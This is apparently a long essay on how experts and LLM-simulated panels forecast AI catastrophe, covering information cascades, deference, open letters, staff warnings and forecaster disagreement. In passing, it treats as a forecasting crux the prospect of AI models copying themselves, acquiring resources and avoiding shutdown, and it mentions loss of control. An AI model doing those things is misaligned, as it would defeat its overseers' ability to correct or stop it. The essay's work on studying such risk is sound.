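The first test used questions with known answers. The researchers hid an AI agent's score on one of three cybersecurity benchmarks and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave estimates that had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The results show that the models can make such estimates well, but not that a Delphi process improves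 them, because the panels answered in a single round.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two of the three benchmarks became negative. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI agent each score belonged to. The models were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The second test compared the simulated panels with human ones. In a study of AI-assisted malware, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5.0 points, and the Claude panel by 12.8. The simulated and human panels agreed less about distant or open-ended quantities. When estimating how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under high warming, human experts gave a median of 120 millimetres, while both models'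 medians were about 65. Forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble these harder questions much more than benchmark scores.

Eight of ten simulated experts misread a question about ransomware in the same way. According to their briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five personas on each of two models, from competing companies, started from $165,000, the product of the two figures and the average over all victims. None had copied another's first answer, but they had all read the same ambiguous briefing. The researchers found the problem by reading the models' reasoning and largely fixed it by rewording the question and running the panels again, which would have been much harder with ten human experts.

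### AI forecasters and professional forecasters

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the best AI systems forecast short-term events about as well as skilled people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its top ten bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about early 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The bots' average score was 1.25 points below the professionals', a gap small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the next season, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

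The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer ones.

Combining bots helped only up to a point. In the spring contest, the best single bot scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. The larger teams included weaker bots, so this isn't clean evidence of shared errors, but it does show that adding forecasters can make a forecast worse. Some developers look for models that make different errors. Metaculus notes that the highest-placed open-source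 bot in the spring combined several models and included xAI's Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'.

Market prices are another shared source of error. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* asks whether the top systems are forecasting independently or "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern is reasonable because if twenty systems start from the same price, their agreement mostly reflects that price.

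### Why many runs are not many experts

Running one model a thousand times removes much of the randomness in its answers, but not the errors it learned in training. If the errors of different runs had a correlation of 0.8, a thousand runs would be as informative as 1.25 independent experts. Four models from different companies, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would be as informative as 1.6. Both correlations are illustrative, but they show how a few different models can be more informative than any number of runs of a single model.

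Personas add less diversity than might be expected from their job titles. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's feedback, the personas were only 0.5 points apart, but the models were still 4.4 points apart. Someone who ran only one model would have seen five "experts" agree almost perfectly, with no sign that another company's model would give a noticeably different answer. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas changed the estimates by only 2 or 3 points.

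Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the differences between models, not by the final spread within a panel. Even the differences between models can understate the uncertainty, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. That text includes the published arguments and surveys about AI catastrophe, so a panel of language models that also puts the risk at 5% may only be repeating what human experts have already written.

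## When experts copy one another

Experts can make the same mistake without speaking to one another if they have read the same arguments or watched the same benchmarks, but they can also make it by going along with whoever spoke first. In a deference cascade, people adopt views that others have stated instead of adding their own evidence, so later opinions add little new information. Fifty experts who agree may therefore provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

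### The cascade model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people who care only about being right can still copy one another, so copying need not be a sign of laziness or cowardice. In the paper's model, people choose one after another, and each sees all the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

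Suppose experts must say whether an AI system is dangerous or safe, and both are equally likely at the start. Each expert privately runs a test that gives the right result 70% of the time, independently of the other tests. They then announce their answers in turn. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. Rosa goes first. She has only her own test, so she announces its result, and everyone else can tell what it was.
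2. Karim goes next. If his test agrees with Rosa's, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Elif has heard both. If Rosa and Karim gave different answers, those cancel out and Elif relies on her own test, as Rosa did. If both said "dangerous", Elif says "dangerous" whatever her test shows.
4. Tomás knows that Elif would have said "dangerous" either way, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

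Elif is right to ignore her test. Two announcements of "dangerous" have a probability of 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if the system is dangerous and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.05. A test result of "safe" multiplies the odds of danger by only 3/7, which leaves them at 1.31 to 1, or a probability of 57%.

The same figures show how often the group goes wrong. Rosa and Karim start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases they cancel out, and the next two experts start again with the same chances. The probability of ending in a wrong cascade is

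0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

Adding more experts does not help, because a cascade never ends once it has begun, and the chance that none has begun after ten announcements is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%. By contrast, if 11 experts announced their test results without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 experts, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

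The 25% depends partly on the assumption that undecided people flip a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research since then, assumes instead that they follow their own evidence. Their choices then reveal more about that evidence, and wrong cascades become less common.

| Accuracy of each test | Wrong cascade, if undecided experts toss a coin | Wrong cascade, if they follow their own test | Majority of 11 independent experts wrong |
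|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 80% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | 1% | 0.03% |

Under the coin rule, the last of a thousand experts is right 75% of the time, only five percentage points more often than someone who had heard no other opinions. Together, the other tests would nearly have settled the question, but almost none of their results reached the group.

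The group can do even worse if its best-informed member speaks first. Suppose Rosa's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. Karim's test can no longer cancel hers, so he follows her, and so does everyone after him. The group is then right 71% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest hearing from the least accurate people first may be better, although they doubt this order would arise by itself. In public debate about AI, the most eminent people are usually heard first and by the most people.

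Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in the model understands that the crowd's view is based on about two tests, so public evidence weaker than a single test can make people consult their own results again. In one example with 1,000 people and 75% accuracy, the chance of ending in a correct cascade is 81% without outside evidence. It rises to 86% if an average of one extra test result becomes public, and to 98% if the average is ten.

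### Experts who state probabilities and reasons

AI experts can avoid much of this problem because they can say more than "dangerous" or "safe". If Rosa could state a probability, she would say 70% after an alarming test and 30% after a reassuring one. If she said 70%, Karim would say 84% when his test agreed with hers and 50% when it did not. Everyone could work out both test results from these answers, so the evidence would keep accumulating. The 2021 review finds that when people's answers reflect their beliefs this precisely, those who answer later eventually learn the truth almost perfectly.

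Rounding can bring cascades back. Suppose an expert starts from a published median of 5% and has evidence that raises the odds by a factor of 1.4. Her estimate is now about 7%, but if she answers in multiples of five, she will still say 5%. Nobody can tell from her answer that she had any evidence, and the next expert with similar evidence will also say 5%. An unspoken upper limit has the same effect. Experts who think any figure above 50% would make them look like cranks may all say 50% when they believe anything from 50% to 90%. Signing an open letter is a yes-or-no choice, so it is closer to the original model than a forecast is.

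The people in the model also can't show each other their evidence. If Karim could show Rosa his test, she could weigh it directly. AI experts do publish arguments and results, but they can't publish a hunch they can't put into words or a result their employer keeps secret. In those cases, others see only the expert's conclusion, as in the model.

Real experts may be worse than those in the model at judging how much evidence their colleagues' agreement provides. Tomás knows that he learns nothing from Elif's answer, and the thousandth expert knows that agreement among 999 colleagues justifies only 75% confidence. A real expert who saw 999 colleagues agree would probably be much more confident. Nobody publishes a record of who influenced whom, so it is easy to count each copied opinion as new evidence.

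### Whether a follower's agreement adds evidence

Philosophers have argued about how much a listener should care that an expert's supporters are followers. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show why a guru's blind followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. The rule splits the evidence from a leader and a follower into two parts:

likelihood ratio of both opinions = likelihood ratio of the leader's opinion × (chance that the follower agrees when the leader is right / chance that the follower agrees when the leader is wrong)

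A blind follower always agrees with the leader, so the fraction is 1/1. Someone who agrees 80% of the time when the leader is right and 80% of the time when the leader is wrong gives a fraction of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

A follower's agreement adds evidence if the follower checks the leader's work. Suppose the leader is right 80% of the time, and the follower always accepts correct answers but catches half the mistakes. The leader's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4. The follower's agreement doubles it to 8, because the follower is twice as likely to agree when the leader is right as when the leader is wrong. A listener who started at 50% would move to 80% after hearing the leader and to 89% after hearing the follower agree.

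The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman dismissed followers too quickly. His *When experts disagree* argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that the followers Coady has in mind have chosen whom to follow. People who repeat a certain meteorologist's forecasts may know little about the weather but be good judges of meteorologists. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the idea persuasive when applied to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that humans are warming the planet, they would be well placed to know which colleagues deserve trust.

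Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes another defence of followers, from Jennifer Lackey. Lackey separates people who parrot a source from those who depend on it but use their own judgement, by checking its answer or at least its reliability. Lackey argues that the opinions of people who use their judgement add support, and that parrots' opinions add none because parrots form their beliefs irrationally. Lackey sees no need for a general rule that dependent opinions count for nothing.

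Barnett replies that a listener should ask whether they could have predicted the follower's agreement before hearing it. For example, a student called Chad might consider whether Beth is good at logic and then copy her answer in a logic exam. If an onlooker doesn't know what Chad concluded about Beth, his copying is evidence that he thought she was good at logic. If the onlooker already knows, the copying gives them no further reason to trust Beth's answer. This accounts for what Coady and Lackey noticed while keeping most of Goldman's view. The evidence comes from the follower's checking or choosing, and repeating the answer adds nothing to it.

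Experts can agree predictably without copying one another. Barnett imagines millions of people judging a chick's sex by one method and a single person using another. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", a listener should consider both answers equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered the method independently. The same reasoning applies to AI researchers who all accept the same argument for catastrophe.

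Coady's defence is weaker for AI catastrophe than for the weather. People who trust a meteorologist have seen forecasts come true, but nobody has seen a forecast of AI catastrophe tested. Those who defer to Geoffrey Hinton can judge his achievements in neural networks, so their trust is some evidence that he understands the technology, but much weaker evidence that 10–20% is the right figure. Trust can also spread from person to person, if people rely on Hinton mainly because others do.

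### Independent impressions

An expert's independent impression is the probability they would give based only on the evidence and arguments they have assessed themselves. Their view after deference also takes other people's conclusions into account. Dellsén makes a similar distinction in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, using the example of a doctor who gives a second opinion. The doctor may believe a colleague's diagnosis because the colleague is competent. But the patient wants to know what this doctor concludes from the symptoms and test results, and repeating the colleague's diagnosis wouldn't tell them that.

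Experts can learn from one another and still be independent in this sense. Dellsén counts experts as autonomous if they accept a colleague's argument after evaluating it themselves. They lose autonomy only to the extent that they change their minds because of what the colleague believes. Dellsén also accepts that experts should normally base their beliefs on everything they know, including other people's opinions. Autonomy mainly benefits everyone else, because agreement among autonomous experts is a more reliable sign of the truth.

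Suppose an organiser collects three forecasts of AI catastrophe. Irene publishes hers first. Jonas reads it, averages her figure with his own impression, and publishes the result. Kofi reads both figures and averages them with his own impression.

| Forecaster | Independent impression | Published figures they read | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | 30% | None | 30% |
| Jonas | 6% | 30% | 18% |
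| Kofi | 3% | 30%, 18% | 17% |
| Average | 13% | | 21.7% |

The organiser who averages the stated forecasts gets 21.7%, although the average impression is 13%. Irene's impression makes up all of her own forecast and half of each of the others, so it has two-thirds of the weight in the final average. Jonas's has two-ninths and Kofi's has one-ninth. The stated forecasts are also closer together than the impressions, so the experts appear to agree more than their own assessments do.

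It was reasonable for Jonas and Kofi to take Irene seriously, but the organiser can't see how much she influenced them. If all three had written down their impressions, compared them and moved to the average, they would each have said 13%. The organiser's average would then also be 13%, but it might still look as if three people had reached that figure independently.

A fourth forecaster who reported the average of the others' impressions might be the most accurate of the four, but an organiser who already had those three impressions would learn nothing from the forecast. Barnett makes the same point about a student who adopts the majority answer of three friends. An expert's accuracy therefore does not show how much their opinion adds to those already collected.

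### What a signature reveals

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The signatures showed that leading figures in the field took the danger seriously, but gave very little information about its size, because someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%.

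AI researchers who answered surveys after May 2023 could have been influenced by the famous names on the list, but there is little sign of a large effect. In 2022 and again in autumn 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome was, and the median answer was 5% both times. Rounding could have hidden a small change.

The AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 expressed concern and asked for government action. The statement's page listed 1,171 signatories at one point and 1,386 at another, so about 200 people probably signed after they could read others' names.

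Some signatories added comments that gave different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Someone could sign for that reason without having learned anything new about the danger. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote about the liberties of the free world. Others drew on their work. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, cited evaluations in which AI agents discovered and exploited real software vulnerabilities. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities.

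Song and Rahtz give a listener more evidence than a signature alone would. The employees' inside knowledge mostly concerns how fast AI is improving and how close companies are to automating their own research, which the statement emphasises. The statement is therefore better evidence about the pace of AI than about the probability of catastrophe.

A signature can be weaker evidence when influential people have already signed. Suppose an employee who has seen alarming results has a 40% chance of signing, and one who has not has a 10% chance. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the company's leaders have already signed, signing is safe and perhaps expected. If the chances become 60% and 40% as a result, the ratio falls to 1.5. This could have happened with *Pacing the Frontier*, because Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta AI's chief scientist are among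 the signatories. The list doesn't show when each person signed, how many colleagues had the chance to sign, or how many declined.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off public warnings within hours. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine from a 72-hour period. Unlike open letters, the posts show whom people were answering.

| Person | Employer | Time after Coxon's warning | Whose post they answered | Probability of extinction |
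|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | About 1½ hours | Coxon's | More than 10% within a decade |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | About 4½ hours | Hubinger's | None given |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | About 16 hours | Coxon's | None given |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | About 21 hours | Another user's | None given |

The opinions may have been independent even though the timing of the posts clearly was not. Wang called the worry "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job. If they are right, Coxon's post prompted people to reveal opinions they already held, which could have formed separately and for different reasons.

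Social pressure could have worked in either direction. Before September, loyalty to their employer may have kept worried staff quiet. Afterwards, staff who agreed with Coxon could expect praise and a large audience, since Coxon's warning had 24 million views and Hubinger's reply had 40 million. Staff who disagreed had less to gain by saying so, and Zeteo was collecting warnings. Thomas denied that the alarm was marketing and said he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. That makes a financial motive less likely, but friends and colleagues could still have influenced him.

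Better-known people soon joined in. According to Zeteo, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, adds that the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hinton had been giving 10–20% for some time, so he can't have got his figure from Hubinger, but Hubinger might have been influenced by him, and their agreement may therefore not be independent confirmation. Wolfe, by contrast, did not adopt the number in the post he was answering, and wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction".

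The staff are more reliable when they describe their own workplaces. Hubinger would probably know if Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his statement that it had none yet is good evidence. Wang went further and said that nobody had a viable scientific plan for self-improving AI.

Coxon's claim that colleagues privately fear extinction is hearsay, but workplace hearsay can be fairly good evidence. Alexandra cites research showing that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, because they matter to the people who hear them, several colleagues can usually check them, and everyone learns who is unreliable. Those conditions hold reasonably well for rumours about what AI researchers believe, but not for rumours about whether AI will kill everyone, which no colleague can check.

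### How to test for a cascade

The run of posts does not establish that the alarm within AI companies is a cascade, though some critics may suspect it is. Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for cascades where people act in sequence, have private information and observe one another's choices rather than their reasons. The September posts were sequential, but the writers gave some reasons. The economists also looked for cases where nothing else would explain the uniformity, and here there are at least three other explanations. People would say different things in private under each one.

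| Explanation | Private estimates before and after September 2026 | Anonymous and signed answers |
|---|---|---|
| People are deferring to those who spoke first | Rise | Similar |
| People feel pressure to sound alarmed | Stay the same | Signed answers more alarmed after September |
| It has become safer to speak | Stay the same | Signed answers less alarmed before September |
| New evidence about AI has persuaded people | Rise | Similar |

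Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel privately estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, before the July statement. The institute could ask them the same questions again. If their answers have barely changed, the warnings probably revealed existing opinions more than they created new ones, at least among people like the panelists.

If the answers had risen, an experiment could help to separate the effect of deference from that of new evidence. The organisers could give every expert the same recent research, along with any new facts from the warnings, and show the warnings themselves to a randomly chosen half. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much others' opinions had moved them. Many experts have already seen the warnings, so the experiment would work better with the next prominent statement, if the organisers could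 reach experts before it spread.

Researchers could also watch how alarm changes when reassuring evidence appears. In the model, a modest piece of public evidence can overturn a cascade because the cascade rests on so little evidence. Social pressure, by contrast, usually becomes harder to resist as more people conform. If alarm collapsed after one mildly encouraging result, that would suggest many people had been following others without much evidence of their own. If alarm persisted, the cause could be either social pressure or strong evidence.

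### Protecting independence without losing discussion

The simplest remedy is to collect everyone's answer before revealing any. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if early choices stay hidden until several people have decided. The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol both begin with private answers for similar reasons. Organisers of an open letter could do the same by gathering signatures in private, publishing them all at once and reporting how many people they asked.

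Organisers also have to be careful about what they send panellists beforehand. In the cascade model, weak public information released early can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative. A panel that sees the 5% median from an old survey before answering might produce another 5%, and nobody could tell how much of that estimate came from the panel's own judgement.

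Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with a boss or a celebrity, but it makes copying harder to trace. If readers can't see that five panelists come from the same research group, they may count one shared opinion as five independent ones. An organiser can hide panelists' names from one another but keep a private record of them.

It also helps to ask each expert who influenced their estimate and what they would have said without that influence. If Jonas reports that his 18% is the average of Irene's 30% and his own impression, the organiser can calculate that his own impression was 6% (2 × 18% − 30%). Few experts could describe their influences so exactly, and someone who has heard Hinton's figure for years may have no idea what they would think without it. Rough answers would still show whether most of a panel was relying on the same two or three people.

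In *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024), the philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes deciding autonomously from having a different perspective and considers both valuable. Having experts answer privately protects their autonomy but doesn't give them different perspectives. It also doesn't make them well informed, since an expert who answers alone may have misread the question or missed an important argument.

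Discussion can correct such mistakes, as it did in the IDEA studies, and the cascade model offers a possible explanation. Rosa, Karim and Elif go wrong because they hear one another's conclusions but not the evidence, and a good discussion would let them compare their tests. But discussion could also reproduce the cascade if the most senior person gives a number and everyone else adjusts to it.

Organisers can therefore share evidence and arguments before the first private answers, as long as they leave out the authors' probabilities. They should also ask a comparison group to reconsider alone, since Dalkey's control group did just as well without feedback. This would help them check whether the discussion improved the second answers.

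## What disagreement among experts shows

Experts who have copied one another tend to agree, so disagreement is some evidence that they formed their views independently. But it also leaves anyone consulting them with several answers and no obvious way to choose between them. Careful forecasters who have heard the same arguments can still give probabilities of human extinction from AI that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

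### The gap in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

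Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuading others. They think this would be puzzling if the participants were methodically updating on evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the right answer. Consistent with this, the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

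The extreme long-range forecasts don't necessarily reflect poor judgement, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than today's would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the misjudgement of other people's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be only weak support for the sceptics, because people often assume that others think as they do, and that assumption makes those in the majority look perceptive. Superforecasters were probably the majority by the end, since a commenter on the announcement cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

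Some participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. They argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous people, and one participant recalled waiting over a week for replies. The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and more contact between them.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 forecasters

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the earlier tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

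Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They debated online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

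The sceptics and the worried participants could each summarise the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the gap between them. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median worried participant gave 32%, so the dispute did not depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places.

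Academics who work with their opponents don't often change their minds completely either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants in such projects reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those academics could often run a study together to see whose theory did better, which the forecasters couldn't do for 2100.

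The 22 forecasters took part because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not show how divided experts are in general. The tournament's medians are a better guide to that. The collaboration adds evidence that the disagreement can persist through a long and fairly friendly argument.

### What would narrow the gap by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The organisers picked the most promising, each about whether some event would happen by 2030. They asked everyone how likely the event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

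The crux that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find by the end of 2030 that the best models could, outside a laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux's effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
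|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A discovery would push the two further apart in percentage points, while finding nothing would bring them closer. To calculate the expected gap, the researchers used a compromise probability of 22.2% for the discovery, the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds:

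0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The gap would therefore shrink by about one point, or by about 5% on the logarithmic measure of disagreement that the researchers prefer.

Even this modest figure depends on using a compromise between Yael's and Blake's probabilities. A consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because they would already have moved it. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points if the calculation uses Yael's own 31.5%. It falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%, because Blake expects the evidence to reassure Yael.

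Many familiar topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person on each side said that average American economic growth of 4% or more between 2023 and 2030 would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried participant gave 10%. If it did, their median estimates of the chance of catastrophe would be 0.12% and 20%. So even if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts, these forecasters had already said that such a result would leave them about as far apart as before.

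Each side would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For worried participants, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If so, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, and one sceptic said of these researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". For sceptics, the most informative result would be a rise in superforecasters' estimates.

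An expert can sensibly treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. But if the members of each group mostly wait for one another to change their minds, evidence that should narrow the gap between the groups could take a long time to do so.

### Disagreement about when

The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population and very low human well-being.

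| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to still need people, and companies or governments to hold back some powerful systems.

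Many sceptics found their own numbers worrying, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not mean that they considered AI harmless. The two groups disagree largely about whether the danger will arrive this century and whether it will lead to extinction. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently to act.

Some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that a general outlook affects all three. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed that the sceptics in the collaboration spent longer on each question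 and met more deadlines. This is only a hint, because the collaboration had just 22 people, but the institute wants to study whether personality plays a part.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about the risk of extinction. Most people instead choose questions because the topic interests them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of that risk. The interviews produced 75 questions. The resulting diagram, called a conditional tree, branches on whether each event occurs and gives the probability of extinction on every branch.

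Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is high if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. They expressed this value as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

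Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question that scores about 5% on this scale. A forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happens, the forecaster lowers the estimate for catastrophe to 6.2%, and if not, raises it to 29.7%. That would be a big change of mind, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

The most informative question in the conditional-trees study, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and society would respond ineffectively. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's basic freedoms in some country, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. The best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the ones drawn from interviews were on average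 nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The popular questions are a weak baseline because nobody wrote them to be informative about extinction. The best question is also of limited use as a warning, since many people would be dead by the time it was answered. The ratings came from eight sceptical superforecasters. The experts, whose average estimate of the extinction risk was 17%, tended to learn more from questions about whether researchers had managed to align advanced AI. So there may be no single list of warning signs that both sides would accept.

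All these figures rely on people's predictions of how they would react. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, starting in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

### Meeting in the middle or standing firm

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One decides that each person owes $43 and the other says $45. On the conciliatory view, which Christensen holds, each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely until they check.

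Thomas Kelly has defended the steadfast view, which holds that a person should believe what the evidence supports. On this view, someone who has reasoned correctly need not give up their conclusion because an equally able person has made a mistake. But the person who made the mistake also feels that they reasoned correctly. The forecasters have no way to check who is right that compares to the calculator available to the friends in the restaurant.

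A theorem by Robert Aumann seems to support conciliation. It states that rational people who start with identical probabilities must also have identical current probabilities, if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* reports doubts about applying the theorem to real disputes, especially because people rarely start with identical probabilities. The sceptics and the worried group plainly started with different ones.

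People who start with different probabilities can still disagree after weighing new evidence in the same way. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% both learn something that is ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic moves to 1% and the expert to 77%. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 instead of 10. The small changes in the 2023 project could therefore mean that eight weeks of argument contained little new evidence, which is plausible for people who already knew the subject, rather than that they were stubborn.

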